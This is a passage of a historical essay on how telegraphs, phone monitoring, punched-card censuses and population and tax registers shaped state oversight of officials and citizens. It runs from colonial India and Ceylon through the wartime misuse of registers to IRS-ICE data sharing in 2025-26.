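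A telegraph line across an empire was too expensive for a government to reserve for its own use. Britain opened its network to paying customers from the start, and within India a message of sixteen words cost one rupee, which the middle class could afford. When the viceroy, Lord Curzon, announced in 1904 that he would divide Bengal in two, protesters organised a boycott of British goods, and news of the boycott spread across India by mail and telegraph. The government had helped by lowering the rates for press telegrams. In 1908 the telegraph workers themselves went on strike, and the strike spread by telegraph through India and Burma. Later, Jawaharlal Nehru and other leaders of the Indian National Congress kept in touch with its regional offices by letter and telegram.

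In 1910 the colonial government in India made it illegal to print anything likely to stir up hatred or contempt of the King or the government. By 1919 it had fined 350 presses and 300 newspapers, but it did not have enough staff to read everything that appeared, and many of those it had were Indians who sympathised with the nationalists. Headrick concludes that the new communications undermined British rule instead of making it permanent. They were surely one cause among several, but the Indian case is a strong warning against assuming that a government will benefit most from a technology because it paid for it.

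### A governor who did not ask

The governor of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, answered to the Secretary of State for the Colonies in London. A letter took about a month each way, so the governor normally acted first and reported afterwards, and the minister could only approve or disapprove of what he had done. From 1865 they could also exchange telegrams, which eventually took about four hours. In principle, the minister could now give orders before the governor acted.

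Fletcher (2012), in *Communicating Empire*, examined the correspondence to see whether the telegraph gave the capital control over distant officials. Telegrams made up less than one eighth of the correspondence. They mostly supported letters, by announcing that one was on its way or correcting an error in another. In February 1876, for instance, a telegram was sent to request a delay in appointing an auditor until a letter could arrive. Officials also used telegrams to ask for leave. The Colonial Office's rules of 1867 and 1878 still allowed governors to act first and report later.

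Part of the explanation was how the Colonial Office worked. Its clerks passed each letter from desk to desk and commented in its wide margins, and the flimsy telegram forms did not suit this routine. Telegrams were also too short for an argument. In emergencies on the island, the network often did not reach the people who needed it. In 1883, when Buddhists and Catholics fought in the Colombo district of Kotahena, the police had no telegraph and sent a messenger on horseback to fetch the army.

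The governor had his own reasons, too. On 3 May 1884 the Oriental Bank Corporation, whose notes circulated throughout Ceylon, stopped payments. The governor learned of it by telegram and travelled to Colombo, where two other banks asked him to guarantee the failed bank's notes, worth 3.2 million rupees, with government silver. If he had refused, the public might have lost faith in all paper money. He agreed on 5 May and telegraphed London that day about the bank's failure, but he did not mention the guarantee until 10 May. He explained that even a few hours' delay would have been disastrous and that a telegram could not convey the danger. Someone at the Colonial Office asked in the margin of his letter why he had concealed the guarantee.

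The governor may have been right about the bank, since confidence returned and trade resumed within days. Whatever his motives, he was able to decide what his superior knew and when, because London had no other source of information.

Two years later, in March 1886, a shopkeeper, Mohamed Husain, and a merchant, Akilasapillai, sent the governor urgent telegrams about one of his subordinates in Trincomalee, some 250 kilometres away. They reported that the local government agent, a Mr Reid, was enforcing a ban on shop awnings by throwing goods into the street and beating people with horsewhips, and that the shops had closed in protest. The governor asked his colonial secretary to wire Reid for the facts and tell him to avoid force. The records do not show how the affair ended. Men of the complainants' rank could not properly have written to the governor directly, but their telegrams reached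 him, even though no rule had invited such complaints, as the Shah's had in Persia.

Fletcher offers his findings as a correction to Headrick's books of the 1980s, which argued that the telegraph strengthened imperial control. He shows convincingly that routine government in Ceylon went on much as before. But the share of messages sent by telegram is a weak measure of the telegraph's importance, because one order that arrives in time can matter more than a hundred letters.

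### Three British envoys in Japan

One such order comes from Britain's relations with Japan. *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* (Nicholls, 2009) compares three envoys who served in Japan between 1859 and 1900.

In 1864, before the telegraph reached Japan, Sir Rutherford Alcock organised an international fleet to attack the shore batteries of a Japanese clan that had closed the Shimonoseki Straits to shipping. When the foreign secretary, Lord Russell, heard of the plan in August, he wrote to recall Alcock and to warn against military action. The fleet attacked on 1 September, before his letters could arrive, and won within about a week. Russell approved of Alcock's actions after reading his full report in November, but Alcock sailed for home before that letter reached him, believing himself in disgrace.

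His successor, Sir Harry Parkes, had a direct telegraph link with London from 1871. In July 1875 he sent a coded telegram warning that Russia and Japan were thought to be planning an attack on Korea, and urged the navy to occupy Port Hamilton, a Korean harbour. The Foreign Office wired its representatives in Berlin and St Petersburg, who had heard of no such plan, and told Parkes to drop the idea. Nicholls thinks Parkes would probably have gone ahead without the telegraph. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because Parkes had pushed Britain towards war with China in the 1850s before London knew what was happening.

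Apart from this one refusal, Parkes worked much as Alcock had. A telegram could cost £10 12s. 8d., the Treasury demanded economy, and coded messages often arrived garbled. Sir Ernest Satow, the envoy from 1895, used the telegraph every day and had the Japanese government run a line to his holiday cottage. Yet when he asked the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, what policy to follow, he received a few words about trade and little else after that. London could now send its envoy instructions within hours, but nobody there had the time, the knowledge or much reason to do so. The Foreign Office did not set up a Far Eastern department until 1899.

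London did take control once Japan became important. Ministers and officials there wrote the alliance that the two countries signed in 1902, while the new envoy, Sir Claude MacDonald, mainly delivered drafts to the Japanese government and sent back reports. The telegraph line had been in place for about thirty years by then. Nicholls points out that historians disagree about the telegraph's general effect. David Paull Nickles concluded in *Under the Wire* (2003) that it destroyed diplomats' independence. In *The Invisible Weapon*, Headrick came much closer to Fletcher's view than he had in his earlier books, arguing that costs, garbled messages and independent-minded officials kept the effect small at the edges of empires. The Japanese case suggests that the effect depends on how much the capital cares about the place.

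### The sultan's telegraph clerks

The Ottoman government had a more direct interest in watching its own officials. Lewis's *Wired Ottomans* (2018) dates the Ottoman telegraph system to the Crimean War (1853–1856). Yüksel writes in *Ottoman Telegraph Officials Between Guilt and Innocence* that the sultans and their ministers saw the telegraph as one of the best ways to assert their authority in remote provinces and check local officials. Many of those officials understood this. An essay from the University of Houston, drawing on the historian Yakup Bektas, describes how provincial pashas resisted the new lines, while other people raided them for wood and copper.

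But the telegraph clerks who helped the sultan supervise distant officials were distant officials themselves, and complaints about them soon reached Istanbul too. *Rulers of the Provincial Empire* (Kırmızı, 2005) studied governors between 1895 and 1908, some forty years after the first telegraph lines, and found that the centre and the provinces still struggled for power and depended on each other. Governors influenced decisions as well as carrying them out. Histories like these are good evidence of what the government wanted and what its officials resented, but they cannot show whether tax collectors stole less.

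### Phones in Paraguay and Telangana

Modern researchers can test a monitoring tool by giving it to some officials at random and not to others. Two experiments did this with mobile phones, and in both the phones supplied information that the officials had not written themselves.

Paraguay's agriculture ministry employs agents who travel the countryside advising farmers, largely out of their supervisors' sight. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, studied the effect of giving some agents phones with GPS, which let supervisors see where they were. The share of farmers who had received a visit in the previous week rose by about 6 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. Before the random draw that decided who got phones, the researchers asked each supervisor which agents should have them first. The agents whom supervisors picked responded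 more to the phones than the others did. Supervisors therefore knew something useful about their staff that the ministry did not, which is a reason to give them some say in how to use a monitoring tool.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, tested a cheaper method in the Indian state of Telangana, where local officials had to deliver nearly a billion dollars in state payments to 5.7 million farmers. In randomly chosen areas, the government told officials in advance that it would measure their performance by telephoning the farmers. This reduced the number of farmers who did not receive their payment by 7.8 per cent, at a cost of 3.6 cents for every additional dollar delivered. Most of the farmers who would otherwise have missed out still did.

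## What did punched cards add to the census?

Railways and telegrams brought more information to capital cities, but clerks there still sorted and counted it by hand. By the 1880s the American census was the largest data-processing operation in the world, according to Ruggles and Magnuson's *Census Technology, Politics, and Institutional Change, 1790-2020*.

Until 1840 the men who went from door to door did most of the counting themselves. They gave each household one line, wrote how many of its members fell into each category, and added up the columns. Congress kept asking for more detail, and by 1840 the form had eighty cramped columns and many entries ended up in the wrong one. The published results appeared to show that one in fourteen black residents of Maine was insane or "idiotic", and Secretary of State John C. Calhoun, who was responsible for the census, used such figures to defend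 slavery. The physician Edward Jarvis exposed the mistake by showing that the census had listed insane black residents in many northern towns where no black people lived.

From 1850 each person had a separate line, and the completed sheets were sent to Washington to be counted. Clerks there went through every sheet at least seven times, making tally marks on large forms. The office needed at most 170 staff for the 1850 census, 438 clerks for 1870 and 1,495 for 1880. Even so, it didn't finish the 1880 tables until 1887, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing*.

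Before punched cards, some census answers went uncounted. In 1880 census takers asked all 50 million people whether they were single, married, widowed or divorced, but the census office never worked out even the national totals. Hollerith, in *An Electric Tabulating System* (1889), blamed a lack of funds. Francis Walker, who ran the 1880 census, told him that where a statistician stopped was "purely a question of time and money". The government already had the answers, and the bottleneck was tabulating them.

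### A blacksmith on a card

Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on the 1880 census, supplied the 1890 census with a system that recorded each person as holes in a card, which a machine could then count. This account mainly follows *The Electrical Tabulating Machine*, the 1894 paper in which he explained the system to British statisticians.

Suppose a census taker in New York City recorded a 34-year-old white blacksmith who was born in Ireland and was not yet an American citizen. In Washington, a clerk took a blank card of about 3¼ by 6⅝ inches, which the system treated as 288 small squares. A hole in one square meant male, and a hole in another meant white. Two holes together gave the occupation, and others gave the age and birthplace. The clerk made these holes by moving a stylus over a template, which guided a punch above the card. The holes for the district were the same for all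 its residents, so a second tool punched them through five or six cards at once. Each card also had a number so that clerks could find the original entry.

Another clerk laid the card on a hard rubber plate. Each possible hole had a small cup partly filled with mercury below it and a pin on a spring above it. When the clerk pulled down a handle, the card pushed back most of the pins, but a pin passed through each hole into the mercury and closed an electrical circuit. The current moved the hand of a dial forward by one. The blacksmith's card could therefore add one to the dial for men and one to the dial for the foreign-born at once.

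A relay, a switch worked by an electric current, could make a dial advance only if the card had two or more particular holes, such as those for male and foreign-born. The current could also open one of the 24 lids of a sorting box beside the machine. The clerk dropped the card into the open compartment, ready for the next count. At the end of a run, a clerk copied the totals and reset the dials to zero.

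The machine caught some mistakes. If the punching clerk had left out the Irish blacksmith's citizenship, the machine would not have counted his card. It would have counted a woman's card without that hole, because the question applied only to men over 21. But if the clerk had punched "citizen" by mistake, the machine would still have counted the blacksmith's card.

Machines also could not correct false answers. In the discussion of Hollerith's paper, William Ogle recalled that the English census of 1891 had asked workers to mark whether they were employers, employees or neither. Many marked all three, and in some trades recorded employers outnumbered recorded employees.

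### Two hundred workmen in eight boxes

The main advantage of the cards was that they made it cheap to count several facts in combination, which is called cross-tabulation. Consider an invented town with 100 blacksmiths and 100 carpenters:

| Occupation | Under 40, born in the US | Under 40, born abroad | 40 or over, born in the US | 40 or over, born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksmiths | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
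| Carpenters | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Separate tallies would show that half the men are under 40 and half were born abroad. Combining any two of age, birthplace and occupation would reveal nothing more. For example, half the blacksmiths and half the carpenters are immigrants. Only combining all three shows that the younger blacksmiths are mostly immigrants while the younger carpenters are mostly American-born.

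A clerk with a tally sheet could also produce this table, but would have to choose among eight boxes for every man. Five age groups, two sexes and four birthplaces would make forty boxes for each occupation. If somebody later asked about literacy, the clerk would have to go through the original sheets again. With punched cards, an operator could sort the blacksmiths into one compartment and the carpenters into another, wire the dials for age and birthplace, and run each pile through the machine. To answer a new question, the operator could rewire the dials and run the same cards again.

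Others besides Hollerith had the idea of keeping a separate record for each person. Massachusetts had used written cards in its 1885 census, and Hollerith's two rivals for the 1890 contract proposed a slip or card for each person, to be sorted by hand. The Census Office tested all three systems on old returns from St Louis. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* reports that Hollerith took 72.5 hours to prepare his cards, while his rivals took 100.5 and 144.5. Sorting the data into categories then took him 5.5 hours, while his rivals took 55.5 and 44.5.

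For one set of results, Hollerith's system was twice as fast as its nearest competitor, and nearly all of its time went on punching. Further tables would widen the gap. If each took as long as the first, four tables would take Hollerith's system 94.5 hours in total and each rival 322.5.

In the real census, the cards went through the machines four times. A clerk could punch about 500 cards a day, so punching some 62 million took about 124,000 days of work. The Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census* estimates that an average operator tabulated 7,000 cards a day. At that rate, the four runs took about 35,000 days of work, so punching had replaced counting as the bottleneck.

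With punched cards, the government could answer questions it had left unanswered in 1880. For example, it paid pensions to Civil War veterans and their widows and wanted to know how long the expense would last. The 1890 tables showed how many survivors there were at each age.

### Did the machines save five million dollars?

Popular accounts disagree about how much time the machines saved. WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* puts the saving at between a month and a half and three years. But the Hursley Museum's *Punch Card Data Processing* gives six weeks and three years as estimates of how long the count took. The office took six weeks to announce a total population. According to Scientific American's *The Census Of The United States* (August 1890), clerks made that first count on a keyboard machine, so it did not depend on punched cards.

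The three-year figure fits the main tabulation. Columbia Magazine reports that 43 machines did the job in less than three years. At 7,000 cards a day each, 43 machines would need about 820 working days to run all the cards four times.

We can only guess how long the same work would have taken by hand. Smithsonian magazine's *Herman Hollerith's Tabulating Machine* repeats an estimate of 13 years. It also repeats a fear that Congress would be unable to reallocate its seats in time, but that required only each state's population, and for the 1850 census the office had produced those totals with tally marks by December 1851.

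Comparing the 1890 census with the 1880 census gives firmer evidence, but still no clear answer. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* says that publication finished 18 months sooner than for 1880. But the Bureau's *About the 1890 Decennial Census* says that work continued until July 1897, seven years after the count. The 1880 tables took about as long. The early results probably came much faster. WETA reports that by December 1891 the census office had published ten times as much as it had at the same stage a decade before.

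The claim about money is easier to test. WETA says that the machines cut the cost of processing by $5 million. These are the costs and output of three censuses, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census Historical Facts* and *Facts by Decade*:

| | 1880 | 1890 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50.2 million | 63.0 million | 76.2 million |
| Total cost | $5.79 million | $11.55 million | $11.85 million |
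| Cost per person | 11.5 cents | 18.3 cents | 15.5 cents |
| Questions | 26 | 30 | 28 |
| Published pages | 21,458 | 26,408 | 10,925 |

The 1890 census cost twice as much as the 1880 census, though the population had grown by only a quarter. Much of the money went to work that tabulating machines could not make cheaper. The office hired 46,408 census takers, up from 31,382 in 1880, and paid them 15 cents for each farm instead of 10. It also asked about mortgages and surviving Union soldiers, and sent out experts to study subjects such as mining, insurance and churches.

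Punched cards could still have saved money on tabulation even though the census's total cost rose, but hardly $5 million. The whole Washington office had cost $2.4 million for the 1880 census, and in 1889 Hollerith calculated that repeating its work by the old methods in 1890 would cost $3.1 million, without any new questions. The $5 million must therefore be an estimate of what the far more detailed 1890 tables would have cost by hand, and the office would almost certainly not have made those tables by hand.

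The Census Bureau's statement that the count finished "far under budget" also needs qualifying, since it can be true of the tabulation at most. Congress had limited spending to $6.4 million, excluding printing and engraving. For the whole census to have stayed within that limit, printing and engraving would have had to cost more than $5.1 million, when printing had cost $0.7 million in 1880.

The census office spent more and asked more questions. Its printed output grew by 23 per cent, slightly less than the population, so most of the gain was in more detailed tables. Hollerith had predicted this. He expected his system to save time and money, but thought the savings insignificant compared with the chance to compile the census thoroughly. In 1900, when the census covered fewer subjects, the cost per person fell.

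### The rent goes up

Hollerith leased his machines to the government and maintained them. WETA gives the rent as $3 a day per machine. For 43 machines, that comes to about $39,000 over a year of 300 working days, a tiny part of the cost of the census. The contract also set a fine of $10 for each day a machine was out of order, though Hollerith said the office never had to impose it.

For the 1900 census, Herman Hollerith raised the rent on his machines to what the Census Bureau calls "an intolerably high level". The census office paid because his company dominated the field and the office was in a poor position to develop an alternative. Congress had always treated the office as temporary, and had closed it in 1895 with work on the previous census unfinished. In 1902 Congress made it a permanent bureau, which could employ engineers between censuses.

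The bureau cancelled its arrangement with Hollerith. According to The Franklin Institute's *Case Files*, it went back to the slower equipment of Charles Pidgin, one of Hollerith's rivals in the St Louis test, while it developed its own. It opened a machine shop in 1907. One of its engineers, James Powers, designed a tabulating machine with an automatic card feeder, which the bureau used for most of the tabulating in the 1910 census. Hollerith sued over his patents and lost.

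The bureau kept building its own equipment until the 1990s, but Powers left in 1911. He held the patent on the machine he had designed as a government employee, and he founded a company that competed with Hollerith's. That same year, Hollerith's firm merged with three others to form the company that became IBM.

### Thirty-five million accounts

The 1890 machines could only count. By 1894 Hollerith was experimenting with cards that held amounts, such as the acreage and value of a farm, and with a device that added them up. With machines that could add, an office could keep a running account for each named person.

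The United States government did this on a very large scale in the 1930s. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, a worker's old-age pension depended on the wages earned in jobs the scheme covered. The Social Security Board, the agency in charge, therefore needed a record of each worker's wages from 1937 to retirement.

Registration began in November 1936 through the post offices. The application form asked for the worker's name, address, employer, date and place of birth, parents' names, sex and colour. By the end of 1937 the Board had issued more than 35 million account numbers. Workers received a small paper card with their name and number. Clerks in Baltimore punched another card for each account, with the number, the name and details such as the date of birth.

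From January 1937, employers deducted 1 per cent from the first $3,000 of each worker's annual wages and paid the same amount themselves. They also had to report each worker's name, Social Security number and wages to the Treasury's tax collectors, twice for 1937 and then every quarter. This third-party reporting meant that the Social Security Board did not have to ask workers what they had earned. If each of the 35 million workers had one employer, quarterly reports would require 140 million wage cards a year, more than twice as many as the whole 1890 census used.

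Clerks punched the wage cards, and machines sorted them by account number. The office could then match them with the account cards using a collator, which IBM introduced in 1937. In the Hursley Museum's example, which uses customers' orders, the collator held a card from one sorted deck while cards from another passed, until it found one with the same number. A tabulator could then add the new wages to the old total.

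Census totals could guide policy, including the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, which Ruggles and Magnuson say census officials helped to plan. But an office could not use them to work out one person's pension, which required a record of that person's wages. The Social Security Board held such a record for Ida May Fuller, a retired legal secretary in Vermont, who received the first monthly pension cheque in January 1940. It was for $22.54, and she had paid $24.75 in contributions over three years.

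Mistakes also mattered more in these accounts. A wrongly punched census card changed a national total by one, but a wage report with a wrong or missing number could cost a worker part of a pension, so the Board's staff had to trace the worker and correct the record.

The system also depended on employers who kept payrolls, because punched cards could only process wages that employers reported. Congress at first left out farm labourers and domestic servants, after the Treasury warned that collecting contributions from so many small employers would be hard.

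## What happened when records made for one purpose were used for another?

Using existing records for a new purpose takes little work, because most of the work goes into making them. Suppose a city keeps a card for each of its 800,000 residents, and someone wants a list of everyone of a certain religion. A clerk who checks one card every three seconds gets through 9,600 in an eight-hour day, so ten clerks would finish in under nine days. If the cards didn't record religion, somebody would have to ask all 800,000 people.

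Once a record exists, expense is therefore a weak barrier to using it for another purpose. People on a register depend for protection on the law, on what the record's designers left out, and on the officials who hold it, all of which were tested in the Second World War.

### The Dutch population register

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistical office, described a new system of population registration that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify town halls' work and help social research. According to DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*, he also wanted to use statistics to plan and "improve" the population, a common ambition at the time. An official named Lentz helped by introducing a personal index card.

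Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940. By early 1941 Lentz, then head of the registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Roma. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, conclude that these registers and the related identity cards played an important role in the arrests that preceded deportation to the death camps. About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France.

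Registers cannot explain all of that difference, because the three countries also differed in how Germany ruled them and in how easily people could hide or flee. A comparison within the Netherlands is stronger evidence. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, although they were strangers in the country. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration. Having already fled once, the refugees may also have been quicker to hide, but avoiding registration was part of hiding.

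### Punched cards or paper?

Germany changed how its census defined Jews between 1933 and 1939. The census of June 1933, a few months after Hitler took power, asked about religion and counted about 500,000 Jews. In May 1939 the government added a card that asked for the religion of each grandparent, because the race laws of 1935 defined Jews by ancestry. That census counted about 330,000 people as Jews under the laws, in a territory that now included Austria and the Sudetenland.

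Seltzer and Anderson classify such records by how precisely they locate people. Macrodata are totals for a country or a large city. They are useful for policy and propaganda but give little help in finding individuals. Mesodata are totals for areas as small as a village or a city block. Microdata are records of individuals, such as names and addresses.

Edwin Black argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) that punched cards were central to the Nazi persecution of Jews. IBM's German subsidiary supplied the machines that processed the censuses, and Black holds that these machines let the Nazi state identify and deport Jews faster and on a larger scale than it otherwise could have. He contrasts the Netherlands, where punched cards were well established, with France, where they were not.

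Critics of the book object that the persecutors could use paper records instead of machines, and often did. In Germany, the secret police relied heavily on card files that they forced Jewish organisations to keep. In occupied Poland and the Soviet Union, where most of the victims lived, the Germans drove whole communities into ghettos or shot them near their homes, and seldom needed an index of individuals. Officials had tracked people without machines before. In 1884 the authorities at the San Carlos reservation in Arizona gave each Native American man a numbered brass tag, which he had to wear at all times. An officer investigating illegal deer hunting could walk along a line of men and pick out suspects by their tags.

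For the invented city register, a sorter that handled 400 cards a minute would get through 800,000 in about four working days, saving the ten clerks less than a week. But if the cards were not already punched, punching them at the 1890 census rate of 500 a day would take one clerk 1,600 days. Punched cards therefore had only a modest advantage over a good paper register for drawing up a single list. Their advantage was much larger when officials wanted to count people by several characteristics at once, such as age, trade and district. Black's argument is stronger for that kind of planning than for finding people, which depended mainly on whether a register recorded religion or ancestry at all.

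### The delays of René Carmille

René Carmille, a French army comptroller, had promoted punched-card machines before the Second World War and proposed a personal number for mobilising recruits. After France's defeat in 1940, he persuaded the Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany, to create a civilian population service under his direction. Its hidden purpose was to keep track of demobilised soldiers so that France could call up an army again.

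The military letters approving this plan survive, some stamped "very secret", according to a 2018 article by the retired statistician Gérard Lang in *Statistique et société*'s issue *À propos de l'Intelligence Artificielle*. Carmille's staff gave people 13-digit numbers based on their sex, date of birth and place of birth. France still uses these numbers for social security.

The service held two sets of records that could have exposed Jews. In July 1941 it ran a census of occupations in the unoccupied zone, and question 11 was "Are you of Jewish race?" Lang writes that Carmille could not keep the question out. Lévy (2020), in *Justice pour René Carmille*, believes Carmille accepted it as a decoy to win the trust of the commissioner for Jewish affairs. Nobody has found a tabulation of the answers. The only use Lévy knows of was to excuse some young men from compulsory youth camps.

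The other set was more dangerous. A law of June 1941 ordered all Jews to register with the local prefect and declare their occupation and property. About 110,000 of their forms went to Carmille's offices in Clermont-Ferrand and Limoges for processing. He insisted on complete control of the work, repeatedly raised technical difficulties, and told his staff orally to go slowly. Many of those registered had no number because they had been born abroad or in Alsace, which Germany had annexed, and this gave him another excuse for delay.

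After almost three years, the result was a thick table that counted Jews by sex, place of residence, nationality and occupation, and contained no names. It was still unfinished when the Germans arrested Carmille in February 1944. They tortured him and deported him to Dachau, where he died in January 1945. A demographer found the table in 1946.

The delay, the anonymous table and the lack of any tabulation of question 11 are good evidence of obstruction. The spoken instructions are harder to verify, because Carmille had good reason not to write them down. Lévy is a sympathetic witness, writing in the alumni magazine of the engineering school both men attended. Seltzer and Anderson are much harsher. They group Carmille with Lentz among officials who exposed vulnerable people through professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism, and they cite a 1996 French official inquiry. Lang argues that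 this inquiry mixed up the different files.

Carmille did not control every use of the system he built. His service also processed compulsory change-of-address reports, 4.4 million in 1942 alone, which were useful to the police as well as to a future army. In Algeria, his office gave Jews numbers with a separate first digit. After the Allies landed there in November 1942, the French army in Algiers used his files to mobilise quickly, and it put Algerian Jews into separate labour units under harsh discipline.

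Carmille also could not protect people whose names were in other files. On 16 and 17 July 1942 French police arrested 13,152 Jews in Paris, most of them foreign or stateless, and fewer than a hundred survived. The police worked mainly from a file of foreign Jews that André Tulard kept at the Paris police headquarters. According to Lang, that file does not seem to have drawn on the declarations that reached Carmille. Other officials were more willing to help the government. Henri Bunle, who ran France's older statistical office, twice offered in 1941 to centralise the information on Jews, but the government declined.

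### City blocks and names in the United States

From 1929, a strong United States law allowed officials to use census answers only for statistics and barred them from showing the answers to outsiders or using them "to the detriment" of the people who gave them. Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion* describes how Japanese Americans lost that protection within a few months.

After the Census Bureau repeatedly refused requests from the FBI, the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed a law in late 1939 that would let investigators read individual census answers. The bureau's director, William Austin, opposed it. The administration dropped the idea early in 1940 because it feared that people would refuse to answer that year's census and that it would lose votes. Austin had to retire in early 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, began working to change the law within days of taking office.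 This was months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, so the war alone does not explain the bureau's change of course.

The US Census Bureau published its first special tables on Japanese Americans two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 it gave the army counts for small districts called census tracts, and later it supplied maps showing the number of Japanese Americans in each city block. It also sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with their removal. The data contained no names, so they arguably complied with the letter of the law. But officers planning to clear a neighbourhood could use them to work out where to go and how many people to expect.

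In January 1942, census director J. C. Capt told the Census Bureau's advisory committee that if the military wanted the names of missing people, he would give it "further means of checking individuals". He arranged an amendment to the Second War Powers Act that set aside the census confidentiality rule, and Congress passed it in March. A senator pointed out that the army could then compare its list of evacuees with the census to see whom it had missed. That year the government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from their homes.

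The Census Bureau long denied that it had released any names. From the 1960 census on, according to Okamura's *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, it even advertised that it had refused to give them to the War Department, a claim Okamura disputes. Then Anderson and Seltzer found an August 1943 request in Commerce Department files. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the Treasury asked for the name and address of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and that the bureau supplied them within seven days. Seltzer took this speed as a sign that officials had done such things before, but no record of a similar release elsewhere has been found. The bureau's spokeswoman replied in the Los Angeles Times (2007) that its wartime actions were legal, which was true by August 1943. Congress restored confidentiality in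 1947.

The army used public notices to order people to leave, and most obeyed, so it could probably have carried out the removal without names from the census. The block counts made planning easier, but it is unclear by how much.

Some governments later changed the records themselves. The Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the population register soon after the war, and they deliberately keep the register decentralised. Some statisticians question only a sample of the population, which gives good totals but leaves out most of the people someone might want to target. In one sensitive survey, researchers kept the answers and the names in separate files and stored the linking file abroad, beyond the reach of domestic courts. However, Seltzer and Anderson note that some minority groups campaign for more detailed questions about themselves, because they need the figures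 to prove discrimination.

### The tax computer that Congress did not want

In the 1970s American legislators had a chance to discuss the reuse of tax records before the government built a new system to hold them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) kept its main files on magnetic tape in West Virginia and updated them once a week. About seven million returns a year failed to match an existing account, for example because of a wrong Social Security number, and had to go back to a regional centre for correction. The IRS wanted to replace this with a Tax Administration System, which would keep taxpayers' files at ten regional centres and let staff call up an account within seconds from about 8,300 terminals. It would also keep five years of each taxpayer's history instead of three.

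The plan reached Congress soon after the Watergate scandal, in which investigators learned that President Nixon had tried to use the IRS against his enemies. The press had also called one of the IRS's existing computer systems, an intelligence index, a secret "hit list". Senate investigators found that the index had encouraged agents to collect information with little connection to tax. Charles Vanik, chairman of a House oversight subcommittee, feared that the new system could become one of "harassment, surveillance and political manipulation".

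Congress asked its advisers on technology to examine the plan. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A Preliminary Analysis of the IRS Tax Administration System* (1977) is mostly a list of questions, because the office thought that the IRS had explained too little for anyone to judge the system. Three of them bear directly on repurposing:

- **Linkage.** Which records did the IRS plan to connect, and what unintended effects might follow? The IRS wanted, for instance, to give a collector one profile of everything a taxpayer owed. The office also asked how the system would connect to those of other agencies and private firms.
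- **Derived data.** Could the system create new facts by combining old ones? The IRS itself gave a harmless example. With five years of incomes, it could find people who would save tax by averaging their income over several years but had not asked to. The same five years, with medical deductions and changes of marital status, might also reveal an illness or a divorce.
- **Surveillance.** Did Congress need to define how far the government could use the system to watch citizens?

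The IRS told the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that its proposed computer system would collect little new information and nothing about religion or politics, according to the GAO's *Privacy Implications of IRS' Proposed Tax Administration System* (1978). This only partly addressed the privacy risks, since linking records and deriving data from them can create risks without any new information. The GAO had earlier found no plans that would break privacy law and no secret attempt to link the system with others, according to its *Review of Several Aspects of the Internal Revenue Service's Proposed Computerized Tax Administration System* (1977).

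The auditors were more critical of the financial case. The IRS had overstated the expected benefits by about $607 million and could not document another $458 million, according to *Lessons for the Future*, a summary of the auditors' final report. Half the benefits in a revised estimate were again overstated or undocumented. The auditors also thought the law might need tighter rules on linking records and on derived data. By March 1978 the government had dropped the plan and was asking for money to upgrade the old system. The GAO's *An Analysis of IRS' Proposed Tax Administration System* (1978) attributes the decision to uncertain costs and benefits and to privacy concerns. Time's *An Overtaxed IRS* puts more weight on politics, describing a Congress "spooked" by the idea of an all-seeing tax office.

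Both reasons were probably real, and the weak financial case made it easier to act on the worries about privacy. As a result, the IRS had to go on correcting returns through its slow weekly cycle. In 1976 Congress also barred the IRS by law from giving taxpayers' information to other agencies except under strict conditions.

### Tax, benefit and immigration records in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove "information silos". Agency heads had to give designated officials prompt access to unclassified records and make it easier for agencies to share and combine them. Trump also sought data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order's stated aim was to find waste, fraud and abuse, but the administration also wanted to use tax and benefit records for immigration enforcement.

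Courts have allowed some reuses of records and blocked others. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the government's cost-cutting team read Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In August a federal judge in California stopped the health department from giving immigration authorities the suing states' records from Medicaid, the health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. In December he allowed the department to share basic details such as addresses, but not medical information.

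The clearest ruling concerns tax records, which a court found the IRS had unlawfully shared with immigration authorities. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, asked the IRS for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people it suspected of living in the country unlawfully. Many such people file tax returns, often with a special taxpayer number. The IRS began processing the requests in July 2025 (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

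The law required ICE to supply a taxpayer's address before receiving information, which made it hard to use the IRS to look up addresses. But the IRS accepted any request with a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if the number was not a real postal code. It had shared 47,289 records, about one for every 27 people on ICE's list, by the time a district judge blocked the policy in November.

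On 8 September 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the block (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The government had argued that the block hindered law enforcement. Judge Cornelia Pillard replied that the government should take that complaint to Congress, and objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". The court found that the arrangement likely violates the law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The preliminary injunction stops the IRS from sharing records under this policy while the lawsuit continues, but ICE had already received the 47,289 records before the district judge acted.

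## How did computers raise tax collection?

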